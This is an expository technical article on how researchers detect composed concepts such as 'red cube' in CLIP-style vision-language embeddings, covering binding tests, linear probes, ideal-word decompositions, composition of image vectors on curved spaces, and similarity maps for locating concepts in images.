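# Detecting composed concepts in vision-language models with linear probes and concept directions

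## What is a composed concept, and what does it mean to detect one?

A vision-language model is a neural network that works with images and text. Many such models turn an image into a list of several hundred numbers and a phrase into another list of the same length, so that a program can measure how well the image and phrase match. Researchers call each list an embedding, or a vector. A composed concept joins simpler concepts into one, as "red cube" joins a colour and a shape. Detecting a composed concept means deciding, from the image's embedding alone, whether the image shows it.

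Researchers mostly try to detect composed concepts with linear methods, which multiply each number in the embedding by a weight and add up the results. These methods need little computation and are easy to inspect. It is hard to settle whether they suffice for composed concepts, partly because people use the word "detect" for tasks of very different difficulty.

One picture shows a red cube next to a blue sphere, and another shows a blue cube next to a red sphere. Both contain something red, something blue, a cube and a sphere. They differ only in which colour belongs to which shape.

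Colour and shape are factors, or ways things vary, and red is a value, one setting of a factor. (Some papers call the factor itself a "concept".) *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) treats a composed concept as a choice of one value from each factor. Eight colours and three shapes give 24 composed concepts from eleven values, and the gap grows quickly as factors are added. This is why researchers are interested in whether a model's vector for "red cube" is roughly the sum of a vector for red and a vector for cube, which Trager and colleagues call "ideal words". However, a pair such as (red, cube) describes a single object. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) acknowledges that one such list of values leaves out how attributes attach to objects, and describing the picture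 with the cube and the sphere takes two lists.

### How CLIP compares a picture with a phrase

Most evidence on this subject concerns CLIP, a model from OpenAI. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP is a dual encoder, with one network that processes the image and another that processes the text, neither with access to the other's input. A final linear map takes each network's output into a shared vector space, called the embedding space.

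Closeness in that space means cosine similarity. For two vectors u and v it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the inner product (multiply matching entries, then add) and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. CLIP rescales every embedding to length one, so the cosine is just the inner product.

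At each training step the model receives a batch of N image-caption pairs (Radford and colleagues used N = 32,768) and computes the similarity s_ij of every image i with every caption j. The loss for image i is

−log [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ],

which is small when the image's own caption scores well above all the others. The temperature τ, which the model learns during training, sets how much small differences in similarity count. A matching loss makes each caption single out its own image, and training minimises the average of the two. Over many steps this raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Notice how little this asks for. The caption "a red cube and a blue sphere" has to beat whatever other captions happen to be in the batch, and "a blue cube and a red sphere" will seldom be one of them.

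To classify pictures with CLIP, a user embeds one phrase per class, such as "a photo of a red cube", and picks the phrase whose vector has the highest cosine with the image vector. The score for a text vector t and an image vector y is t · y, a weighted sum of the numbers in y. The text vector is therefore a linear classifier on image vectors, with weights that come from a phrase instead of labelled examples, which is why Uselis and colleagues describe prompts as linear probes. A text vector is a usable direction for classifying images, but usually not the best one. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, without using any of its 1.28 million training images. On most datasets, though, their text-derived classifiers scored 10 to 25 points lower than linear classifiers trained on the same CLIP embeddings with labelled images.

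The vector y stands for the whole picture, but an image encoder computes many other vectors along the way. A Vision Transformer, the type of encoder in Radford and colleagues' best model, cuts the picture into square patches and keeps a vector, called a spatial token, for each. An image 336 pixels wide and high, cut into patches 14 pixels wide and high, has 576 spatial tokens. Another vector, the summary token, gathers information from all the patches, and a linear map turns it into the image's embedding. In the text encoder, the vector at the end-of-text marker serves the same purpose. Only these summary vectors enter the loss, so nothing in training directly requires the vector of a patch showing the cube to lie near the vector for the word "cube".

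### Values, single objects and binding

The easiest task is to recognise each value. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) defines success as scoring every value present in the scene higher than every absent value of the same factor. For the picture with the red cube and the blue sphere, "red" and "blue" must both score higher than "green", and "cube" and "sphere" must both score higher than "cylinder". The swapped scene requires the same rankings, so a model can pass this test on both pictures without being able to tell them apart.

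*Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (2022) tested whether CLIP could recognise composed concepts in computer-drawn pictures of a single cube, sphere or cylinder in one of eight colours. Given five labels per picture, one of them right, CLIP chose correctly in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on which colour-shape pairs were in the set. These high scores are no evidence that CLIP represents the combinations as such, because each picture has only one colour and one shape, so a model can choose "red cube" by recognising red and cube separately.

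Binding, the representation of which attributes belong to which object, becomes testable only when a scene holds several objects. The definition that Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh propose has two parts. The model must recognise values, as above, and every object in the scene must also score higher than every combination that is absent:

min over objects present of s(image, object) > max over combinations absent of s(image, combination).

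Now "red cube" and "blue sphere" must score higher than "blue cube" and "red sphere". The definition requires the correct ranking for every scene, whereas experiments report how often a model gets it right.

CLIP mostly fails the two-object test in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, where two of the four wrong labels recombine the colours and shapes in the picture. It scored 27% and 31% on the two larger sets of colour-shape pairs and 7% on a set of just two pairs. Random guessing would score 20%. A more informative baseline is a model that recognises colours and shapes but can't tell which go together. Three of the five labels name only things in the picture, so such a model should be right about a third of the time, which is close to CLIP's scores on the larger sets. A simpler version of the test offers only the right caption and the swapped one. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves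 like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, ran it on three sets of synthetic scenes and found accuracies of 0.56, 0.51 and 0.50, where chance is 0.50.

All these tests compare an image embedding with a text embedding. A failure could mean that the image embedding lacks the information, or that the information is there but the text embedding does not align with it. To tell which, researchers have to train a classifier on image embeddings alone.

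### Linear probes and concept directions

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a frozen model's embeddings to predict a label. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Their probe takes a vector h from inside the network and computes softmax(Wh + b), where the matrix W and the vector b are the probe's own weights and the softmax turns scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only W and b. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers, which measure something without changing it.

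Alain and Bengio attached linear probes along the depth of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and the error fell from 94% after an early block to 31% after the last. A later layer cannot contain more information about the picture than the layer that feeds it, but the later layers hold the information in a form that a weighted sum can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file as a dump of hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can recognize the lion only in the photograph. When a linear probe fails, the information may therefore be missing, or it may be present in a form the probe cannot use.

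Koishigarina and colleagues used probes to study the binding puzzle, training one for each shape to predict that shape's colour from the embedding of a two-object scene. On scenes from CLEVR, a collection of rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders, the probes on image embeddings were right 96% of the time, against 12% for guessing among eight colours. On the same collection, CLIP chose the right caption over the swapped one only 56% of the time. So the image embedding does distinguish a red cube and blue sphere from a blue cube and red sphere, but comparing it with the caption vectors mostly fails to reveal the difference.

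A concept direction is a vector in the embedding space along which the presence of a concept is supposed to vary. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) train a linear classifier, or probe, to separate examples of a concept from random examples, and use the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024) uses the mean CLIP embedding of all images with a red object as the vector for red, and does the same for composed concepts such as "red sphere". A third option is to use the text embedding of the phrase. These methods may give different directions, and a paper that refers to "the" direction for "red cube" has usually chosen one of them.

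### Linearly represented, linearly accessible

Behind all of these methods stands the linear representation hypothesis. In the notation of Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, it says that

y = Wz, at least approximately.

Here y is the embedding, the numbers in z measure how strongly each concept is present in the input, and each column of the matrix W is the vector for one concept. The embedding is then a weighted sum of concept vectors. Only the step from z to y has to be linear, so z can depend on the pixels in any way.

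The entries in z determine whether a readout can separate the picture from its swap. If z has only one entry each for red, blue, cube and sphere, the two pictures have identical lists and hence identical embeddings, so no readout could separate them. If z also has an entry for "red cube", their lists differ and their embeddings can too. The choice of concepts also matters when probing language models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) recounts an experiment on a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black stone" against "white stone" reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%.

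Lee and colleagues also separate a strong form of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, that some are. The strong form has counterexamples, such as language models that place the days of the week on a circle. The weak form is so loose that hardly anything could refute it. Their survey counts 612 papers that used the term by the end of 2025, and a good share of them assume the hypothesis to justify linear probes and similar tools.

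Superposition is the encoding of more concepts than the space has dimensions, which forces their vectors to overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in small networks trained on synthetic data. When features were rare enough, one network represented five of them in two dimensions, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, so the presence of one concept looks like a faint presence of others. CLIP is a natural candidate for superposition. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) assumes that the world has far more kinds of object than CLIP's space has dimensions, and far more attributes too, even before these are combined.

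With overlapping vectors, "linear" splits into two claims. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call concepts linearly represented if the embedding is a weighted sum of concept vectors, and linearly accessible if a linear probe can also recover the strength of each concept to within a small error. Write a_j for the vector of concept j and b_i for the probe vector of concept i. The probe's reading is

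b_i · y = Σ_j z_j (b_i · a_j),

so the probe for red responds to every other concept whose vector is not perpendicular to b_red.

In an invented two-dimensional example, red lies along (1, 0) and cube along (0.6, 0.8). Although these directions overlap, the probe vector (1, −0.75) recovers the strength of red exactly, because its inner product is 1 with red and 0 with cube. If blue is added along (0, 1), the same probe gives −0.75 for blue, so an image with something red, something blue and a cube yields 0.25 for red instead of 1. No other probe vector fixes this, because in two dimensions only the zero vector is perpendicular to both cube and blue. This means no linear probe can recover red's exact strength, even though red is still linearly represented. A probe can sometimes still detect whether red is present despite interference, because it needs only a threshold between the two cases,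 but this also fails with enough overlapping concepts.

A non-linear decoder may do better if it can assume that few concepts are present at once. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), which studies text embeddings, builds on this assumption. For example, a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal involves tennis, two players and a decisive win, and almost none of the other things a text could be about. Garg and colleagues prove that making concepts linearly accessible requires more dimensions than representing them for a non-linear decoder.

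### Why it matters whether a probe is right

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, want to act on probe results. If CLIP's image encoder failed to store which colour goes with which shape, the remedy would be to retrain it. If the encoder stores this binding but the text embeddings don't capture it, then, as Koishigarina and colleagues argue, a small linear correction to the text embeddings may be enough. A misleading probe would lead researchers to fix the wrong part, and they may see no sign that it is misleading. Kim and colleagues warn that even a random set of images produces a concept direction, so they retrain theirs, typically 500 times, and keep only those that give consistent results. A probe for a composed concept can also learn the wrong thing. If each training picture for a "red cube" probe shows only one object, the probe may learn "something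 red and a cube somewhere", score perfectly on more pictures of that kind, and then wrongly detect a red cube in a picture of a blue cube beside a red sphere. Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe a related failure under superposition, in synthetic data, where a probe that is perfect on the combinations in its training data can fail when familiar concepts occur together in a new way.

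## Can the vector for a phrase be built from vectors for its parts?

Researchers were adding and subtracting vectors to combine meanings before CLIP. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that this works with vectors for single words, learned from text alone. For example, if you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the nearest word is "queen". Kiros, Salakhutdinov and Zemel (2014), in *Unifying Visual-Semantic Embeddings with Multimodal Neural Language Models*, tried the same thing in a space that holds both words and images. They took the vector of a photograph of a blue car, subtracted the vector for "blue", added the one for "red", and found that the closest images were of red cars.

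There is a simple reason why this worked. Their text encoder just added up the vectors of the words in a caption. Training pulled v_blue + v_car towards pictures of blue cars, and v_red + v_car towards pictures of red cars, so

image of blue car − v_blue + v_red ≈ v_car + v_red ≈ image of red car.

The model was designed to represent text by adding word vectors, and training aligned the image vectors with these text vectors. Kiros and colleagues showed example searches but reported no accuracy figure. They expected sensible results only if the model recognised what was in the picture, the subtracted word applied to the picture, and the collection contained a suitable image.

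Kiros and colleagues also trained an LSTM, a network that reads a caption word by word and updates its state after each word. The arithmetic worked much less well with this encoder, but the LSTM was far better at matching pictures with captions. On Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, it ranked a correct caption first for 14.8% of images, compared with 4.5% for an earlier system that they consider roughly equivalent to adding word vectors.

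CLIP's text encoder is a transformer, so the vector for a phrase depends on all its words jointly. Changing "red" to "blue" could shift the vector differently in "red cube" than in "red sphere", so experiments are needed to tell whether a phrase's vector is the sum of vectors for its parts.

### Ideal words

Trager and colleagues start from a complete grid of phrases, one for each combination of values. They call the phrase vectors decomposable ("linearly factored" in the conference version) if each value can have a vector of its own such that

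u(red, cube) = u(red) + u(cube),

and likewise for every other cell of the grid. With more factors there are more terms. An equivalent condition compares only the phrases themselves: the difference between two phrase vectors must depend only on the values in which they differ. "Red cube" minus "blue cube" must equal "red sphere" minus "blue sphere", which makes the four phrases the corners of a parallelogram.

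The value vectors in this equation are not unique. Anyone can add some arbitrary vector to every colour and subtract it from every shape, and all the sums stay the same. Trager and colleagues therefore centre the decomposition:

u(red, cube) = u₀ + u_red + u_cube,

where the colour vectors must sum to zero and so must the shape vectors. A decomposable set has exactly one solution of this form, and u_red and u_cube are its ideal words. The price of uniqueness is that an ideal word has meaning only relative to the alternatives in the grid. If red and blue are the only colours, the ideal word for red is exactly the negative of the one for blue, and adding green to the grid changes both. Nor is u_red the same as CLIP's embedding of the word "red" on its own.

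Additivity is a demanding condition. If factor i has n_i values, a decomposable set spans at most

1 + Σ (n_i − 1)

dimensions. The 1 is for u₀. Each factor then adds n_i − 1, because its vectors sum to zero and the last one follows from the others. The 24 phrases for eight colours and three shapes must fit into 10 dimensions, whereas 24 arbitrary vectors in CLIP's space would normally span 24. Real phrase vectors are very unlikely to fit exactly, so the practical task is to find the decomposable set closest to them, meaning the one with the smallest total squared distance. The solution takes only averages:

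u₀ = the mean of all phrase vectors,
u_red = the mean of all phrase vectors that contain "red", minus u₀.

Averaging works because the grid is complete. The red phrases include each shape once, and the shape vectors sum to zero, so the average of the red phrases' vectors is u₀ + u_red. Trager and colleagues prove a more general version with weighted averages, in which some values count more than others. The decomposition is the additive part of a two-way analysis of variance, with vectors in place of numbers.

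### A worked example

This invented example uses four phrase vectors in two dimensions: red cube (4, 2), red sphere (2, 4), blue cube (2, 0) and blue sphere (0, 0). Their mean u₀ is (2, 1.5). The two red phrases average (3, 3), so the ideal word for red is (3, 3) − (2, 1.5) = (1, 1.5), and the one for blue is (−1, −1.5). The two cube phrases average (3, 1), so the ideal word for cube is (1, −0.5), and the one for sphere is (−1, 0.5). Adding the mean and the ideal words for red and cube gives (2, 1.5) + (1, 1.5) + (1, −0.5) = (4, 2.5), which is half a unit from the original red cube vector (4, 2).

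| Phrase | Original vector | Rebuilt from parts | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| red cube | (4, 2) | (4, 2.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| red sphere | (2, 4) | (2, 3.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| blue cube | (2, 0) | (2, −0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| blue sphere | (0, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (0, −0.5) |

The residual is (0, −0.5) or (0, 0.5) in every cell, and no other choice of value vectors would remove it. In any additive set, red cube − red sphere − blue cube + blue sphere equals zero, because each value vector appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Here the result is (0, −2), which the averaging formula spreads evenly over the four cells. The residual is the interaction between colour and shape, meaning whatever is true of red cubes beyond what is true of red things and of cubes.

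The interaction is small in this example. The mean squared residual is 0.25, while the phrases lie at a mean squared distance of 4.75 from their centre, so the sums account for about 95% of the spread. Even an error this small can change how an image is classified. An image with the vector (0.9, 1) scores 5.6 for red cube and 5.8 for red sphere with the original phrase vectors. With the rebuilt vectors it scores 6.1 and 5.3, so the classification changes from red sphere to red cube.

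### When text vectors decompose exactly

Trager and colleagues also ask what additivity would mean for the model's predictions. CLIP's training loss turns similarities into probabilities by exponentiating them. If the temperature is absorbed into the vectors, the model assigns a phrase with vector u and an image with vector y a joint probability that satisfies

log p(phrase, image) = u · y + constant.

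They prove that, provided the image vectors span the whole space, the phrase vectors are decomposable exactly when the factors are conditionally independent given any image:

p(colour, shape | image) = p(colour | image) × p(shape | image).

If u is a sum of vectors for the phrase's parts, then u · y is also a sum. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the probabilities factor. Conversely, if the probabilities factor for every image, their logarithms are additive, so a phrase vector and its ideal-word approximation have the same inner product with every image vector. If the image vectors span the space, the phrase vector must equal its approximation.

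The theorem is about the model's probabilities, and it does not establish that CLIP's probabilities factor. It does make the condition easier to judge. Independence is reasonable for a picture of one object, because whether the picture shows something red has little to do with whether the object is a cube. It is less reasonable for a picture with several objects, because with additive text vectors the scores for "red cube" and "blue sphere" add up to the same total as those for "blue cube" and "red sphere", whatever the picture shows.

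A classifier does not need exact independence. If the most likely shape for a given image is the same whichever colour the phrase mentions, and the most likely colour is the same whichever shape it mentions, replacing the phrase vectors with their additive approximations does not change the prediction. The image at (0.9, 1) does not meet this condition. Its best match among the red phrases is the sphere, and among the blue ones it is the cube, with a score of 1.8 against 0. Trager and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the model ranks the values of each factor in the same order regardless of the other factors, for images in every direction of the space, the phrase vectors must be exactly additive.

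### How well CLIP's phrase vectors fit

Trager and colleagues tested the approximation on two sets of labels. MIT-States pairs 115 adjectives with 245 objects, as in "rusty bucket", and UT-Zappos pairs 16 materials and similar attributes with 12 types of shoe. On MIT-States, the average squared distance between a phrase vector and its ideal-word approximation was 0.23, compared with 0.78 between two phrase vectors. On UT-Zappos, the figures were 0.16 and 0.58. The sums are therefore much closer to a phrase's vector than another phrase's vector typically is, but they don't match it exactly.

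Part of this fit has nothing to do with meaning. Phrases that share a word have similar inputs, and even a random network keeps some of that similarity. Trager and colleagues repeated the measurement on a text encoder with random weights and got 0.04 on MIT-States and 0.10 on UT-Zappos, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for the trained encoder. Relative to the spread of the phrases, the trained encoder still does better, at 0.29 and 0.28 compared with 0.40 and 0.71 for the random one. Sets of words that share no text, such as "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", provide stronger evidence. Plotted in three dimensions, their vectors formed roughly parallel edges with the trained encoder but not with the random one.

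A good fit is useful only if the sums can do the work of the originals. To classify an MIT-States image in the ordinary way, CLIP compares it with all 28,175 phrases. With ideal words, 360 vectors suffice, because the score of a sum is the sum of the scores. This also means that the program can choose the best adjective and the best object separately. Trager and colleagues compared three kinds of text vector, without training on any of the images:

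| Text vectors | MIT-States: pair | adjective | object | UT-Zappos: pair | attribute | object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full phrases | 7.7% | 16.2% | 47.8% | 12.4% | 17.1% | 55.7% |
| Separate real words | 10.0% | 19.3% | 49.3% | 8.4% | 10.3% | 51.0% |
| Ideal words | 11.5% | 21.4% | 50.8% | 10.8% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

Ideal words beat the embeddings of separate captions such as "image of a bucket" in every column. On MIT-States they also beat the full phrases that they approximate, probably because most of the 28,175 combinations never occur in the test images and averaging over hundreds of phrases reduces the effect of unusual ones. On UT-Zappos, ideal words recognised attributes more often than full phrases did, but got both parts right less often. There, the interaction between attribute and object apparently carried useful information about which materials go with which shoes.

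Averaging can also remove an unwanted factor. Waterbirds is a set of bird pictures designed to expose reliance on the background. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds when either may appear against land or water, and a classifier that has learned to associate waterbirds with water fails on the unusual combinations. Trager and colleagues wrote prompts for each type of bird with each background and averaged over the backgrounds, so that the background vectors cancelled. This raised accuracy on the worst group of images from 45.3% to 64.6% and average accuracy from 84.4% to 88.0%. A method that Chuang and colleagues had designed for this purpose reached 68.8% on the worst group. On CelebA, where the task is to tell blond from dark hair in pictures of men and women, averaging raised worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 83.9% but lowered average accuracy by about two points. Chuang and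 colleagues' method reached 76.1% on the worst group.

In the retrieval experiment, a user has five photographs of a particular shirt and wants to find an image of "a person wearing [this shirt] sitting on a couch". Trager and colleagues embed the sentence with the ordinary word "shirt", subtract the mean vector of images of shirts in general, and add the mean vector of the five photographs. They tested this on 50 fashion items from the DeepFashion2 dataset and scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the right image in the results. Text alone scored 17.6 out of 100, PALAVRA scored 28.4 by training a new word for each item, and vector arithmetic scored 37.0. Without subtracting the mean for shirts in general, the arithmetic scored 22.1. CLIP's image vectors and text vectors lie in different parts of the space, and subtracting one image mean from another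 cancels that offset. The arithmetic therefore requires only that differences between image vectors match differences between text vectors, which is a weaker condition than "shirt" lying near pictures of shirts.

### Image vectors are harder to split

*Not Only Text* (Berasi, Farina and colleagues, 2025) extends ideal words to image embeddings. It accounts for two problems with images. Photographs of some combinations, such as a blue apple, are scarce, and a photograph of a red car also shows things the phrase "a red car" doesn't mention, such as a road, a driver or a blue sky. The paper also changes the geometry.

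CLIP's unit-length embeddings lie on a sphere, and the sum of two points on a sphere generally lies off it. Trager and colleagues saw no need to worry about this for text, because the model's probabilities depend on inner products and the length of a vector has no meaning of its own there. Berasi and colleagues found that for images a method that respects the curvature works better than plain addition. Their method has four steps:

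1. Find the intrinsic mean μ, the point on the sphere with the smallest average squared distance to the image embeddings, measured along the surface.
2. Flatten the sphere around μ. Each embedding y becomes an arrow from μ whose length is the angle θ between them: Log(y) = θ (y − (μ · y)μ) / ‖y − (μ · y)μ‖.
3. Average the arrows that share a value, as with ideal words. The arrows already average to zero, so there is no mean to subtract.
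4. Add the arrows for the chosen values to get v, and wrap the result back onto the sphere: Exp(v) = cos(‖v‖) μ + sin(‖v‖) v / ‖v‖.

The flattened space is like a map centred on the North Pole that shows distances from the pole correctly but distorts distances between other places. The distortion grows with distance from the centre, and the embeddings are not especially close to it. The supplement to *Not Only Text* shows that they are on average 28 degrees away for UT-Zappos images and 45 degrees away for MIT-States images. On a flat space, the method reduces to ordinary ideal words.

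To handle clutter in photographs, Berasi and colleagues use a weighted average of image embeddings. Within each combination, an image counts for more if its embedding is closer to that of the matching phrase, such as "an image of a rusty bucket". When some combinations have no images, they average over the ones that do, which works as long as each value appears in at least one image. The method can then produce a vector for a blue apple without any images of blue apples. Uselis and colleagues tie success on new combinations to additive representations because these make it possible to fill such gaps.

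The shortcut for missing combinations introduces an error that doesn't occur with a complete grid. If the blue sphere is missing from the worked example, the averages over the three remaining vectors predict (1.33, 2) for it, whereas completing the parallelogram gives blue cube + red sphere − red cube = (0, 2). The true vector is (0, 0). The gap between (0, 2) and (0, 0) is the interaction again. The gap between (1.33, 2) and (0, 2) comes from the averaging, and would arise even if the data were perfectly additive, because the only blue example is a cube and so the vector for blue includes part of the vector for cube. Fitting all the value vectors jointly would avoid this error, but would require giving up the simple formula.

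Berasi and colleagues classified test images with vectors composed from labelled training images, and compared the results with those from CLIP's ordinary phrase vectors. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on combinations that appear in the training images and accuracy on combinations that don't. On UT-Zappos, it rose from 15.3% with phrase vectors to 29.3% with composed image vectors, but on MIT-States it fell from 26.3% to 23.4%. The composed vectors have an advantage because the phrase vectors use no labelled images. The gain on UT-Zappos may therefore come as much from using the dataset's own shoe images as from composition, and the same advantage makes the loss on MIT-States more striking. Weighting the images by their match with the phrase made little difference, as equal weights gave 29.0% on UT-Zappos and 22.9% on MIT-States.

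The geometry mattered more, at least for MERU, whose embeddings lie in hyperbolic space, which curves the opposite way from a sphere. Plain addition scored 5.1% on UT-Zappos and 9.1% on MIT-States, while the method that accounts for the curvature scored 16.0% and 13.7%.

Vaish, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality with Primitives*, question whether the composed vector is needed. They flatten the space in the same way, compute the cosine between the test image's arrow and the arrow for each value, and add the two cosines. With all 28,175 MIT-States combinations as candidates, this raised CLIP's harmonic mean from 9.4% to 10.9%. On Clothing16K, a set of clothing photographs, it raised the harmonic mean from 58.8% to 92.2%, slightly above the 91.7% that ordinary phrases achieve. They conclude that explicit composition is unnecessary, but their method still adds the parts. A cosine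 ignores the length of the arrow, so adding two cosines amounts to giving both arrows the same length, adding them, and comparing the image with the result. The experiment favours giving attribute and object equal weight and comparing in the flattened space instead of on the sphere.

On UT-Zappos, by contrast, using separate cosines instead of summed vectors lowered accuracy from 16.4% to 8.0%. Vaish and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the shoe images and the close correlation between materials and shoe types. With whitening, a transformation that spreads the embeddings out, separate cosines reached 13.8%, still below the 16.7% for summed vectors. A variant that averages the images on the sphere itself reached 22.8%. DINOv2, an image encoder trained without any text, scored 8.2% on MIT-States with separate cosines. This is far above chance for so many candidates, which suggests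 that additive structure in image vectors does not depend on learning from captions.

These experiments all label each image with one attribute and one object. In their work on binding, Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP's embedding of a scene with two objects is close to the sum of two vectors, one for each object.

### Phrases that mean more than their parts

We shouldn't expect a sum of parts to produce the meaning of every phrase. Trager and colleagues use the example "green house". When they gave the phrase to Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text encodings, the word "house" changed what "green" meant in the pictures. They then computed ideal words from five colours and four objects, and the pictures generated from u₀ + u_green + u_house showed houses painted green. For most objects "green" is just a colour, so averaging keeps that meaning and leaves the sense of a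 glass building for plants in the residual.

The weights in the averaging formula determine how much of that sense remains in the ideal word. When Trager and colleagues put all the weight on "house", the ideal word for green reflected only how "green" combines with "house", and scaling it up made the pictures look more like greenhouses. With those weights, the approximation is exact for houses but not for other objects. An ideal word therefore depends partly on which contexts the user includes in the average.

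They also found larger residuals for sets of phrases that include idioms, such as "cold shoulder", "big apple" and "black friday", than for similar sets in which every word keeps its usual meaning. Idioms are rare enough to list, but more ordinary context dependence also causes problems. Pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from sums of vectors for a colour, an object and a setting looked right for "on the beach" and "on a street" but poor for "underwater" and "in a volcano". These pictures are only indirect evidence about CLIP's shared embedding space, because Stable Diffusion uses the vectors of all the words in the prompt, taken before the final map into that space.

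When vectors are built from images, the vector for a part can include other concepts. Berasi and colleagues also turned their composed vectors into pictures, and the supplement to *Not Only Text* lists some failures. Adding "tiger" to "horse" gave something close to a zebra, and adding "dog" to "forest" gave something close to a bear. The vector for "boat" added water to the picture, even when the scene was a desert. Averaging removes background that varies from one photograph to the next, but nearly every photograph of a boat contains water, so the average keeps it.

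## How is a composed text vector matched to a region of an image?

A vector for the whole picture can show that a red cube is present, but not where it is. For that, a program needs an image vector for each place in the picture. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Compute a vector y_i for each place i, which may be a patch, a pixel or a region proposed by another program. In CLIP, y_i is a spatial token from the last layer, after the linear map into the shared embedding space.
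2. Compare each vector with the phrase vector t: s_i = cos(y_i, t). Laid out in the positions of the patches, these scores form a similarity map.
3. Enlarge the map to the size of the image and keep the places where s_i exceeds a threshold.

Given several candidate phrases, a program can instead label each patch with the highest-scoring phrase, and *CLIP-DINOiser* (2023) notes that "background" can be one of the candidates. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) uses the same procedure. On one of its test sets, it tries a range of background thresholds and reports the best result. Choosing a threshold this way requires labelled answers, so someone searching a new picture for a red cube has to guess it.

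An invented example shows why the guess matters. Let red, blue, cube, sphere and grey be perpendicular vectors of length one. The vector for a patch is the sum of the vectors for what it shows, rescaled to length one, and the vector for "red cube" is the rescaled sum of red and cube. A picture with eight patches then gives this map:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
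| Top row | grey wall: 0.00 | edge of red cube against wall: 0.71 | red cube: 1.00 | red curtain: 0.71 |
| Bottom row | blue cube: 0.50 | blue cube touching red sphere: 0.71 | red sphere: 0.50 | red curtain: 0.71 |

A threshold of 0.8 selects the middle of the red cube but misses its edge. A threshold of 0.6 selects the edge too, but also the curtain and the patch where the blue cube touches the red sphere. Researchers usually evaluate such results by intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true regions share divided by the area they cover together. The IoU is 1/2 at the 0.8 threshold and 2/5 at 0.6. No threshold selects exactly the right region, because the edge of the cube has the same score as three patches that show no red cube.

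### Three ways to query a conjunction

A user can embed the whole phrase, add vectors for its parts, or make a separate map for each part and intersect them, for example by taking the lower of the two scores at each patch. In the invented picture, the first two methods agree because the phrase vector is exactly a sum:

| Patch | red | cube | whole phrase or sum | lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
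| red cube | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| edge of red cube | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| red curtain | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| blue cube | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| red sphere | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| blue cube touching red sphere | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Adding the part vectors amounts to adding their maps, so a very strong match for one part can make up for the absence of the other, which is why the curtain is included. With ideal words, the sum also includes the mean vector u₀. The term y_i · u₀ is the same for every phrase at a given patch but differs between patches, so it doesn't affect which phrase scores highest at a patch, but it can raise a patch's score above a threshold.

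Intersecting the maps excludes the curtain, since nothing there looks like a cube. It still gives a false match where two objects share a patch, or where a blurry map for "red" extends onto a neighbouring cube. It also fails when the attribute is true of only part of the object. The tail light of a blue car is red and belongs to a car, so an intersection finds a small "red car" there. Some phrases also don't describe an intersection. A small elephant is small only compared with other elephants, so a map for "small" may well exclude it.

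Of the three methods, only embedding the whole phrase can capture a meaning that the separate words lack, such as the glass building in "green house". It can also reject the patch shared by the blue cube and red sphere, but only if the patch vectors contain something specific to red cubes that the phrase vector matches. CLIP's phrase vectors lie fairly close to the sums of their parts, so we should expect this method to make many of the same mistakes as using the sum.

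### Two systems from before CLIP

Zhao, Puig and colleagues (2017), in *Open Vocabulary Scene Parsing*, built a space in which intersection is a simple operation on word vectors. They placed words and pixels in a space of 300 non-negative coordinates, and trained it so that general concepts have small coordinates and specific ones have large coordinates. A pixel y matches a concept x to the degree

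S(x, y) = −‖max(0, x − y)‖^p,

where the maximum applies to each coordinate separately and p is a fixed power. The score reaches its highest value, zero, when y is at least as large as x in every coordinate.

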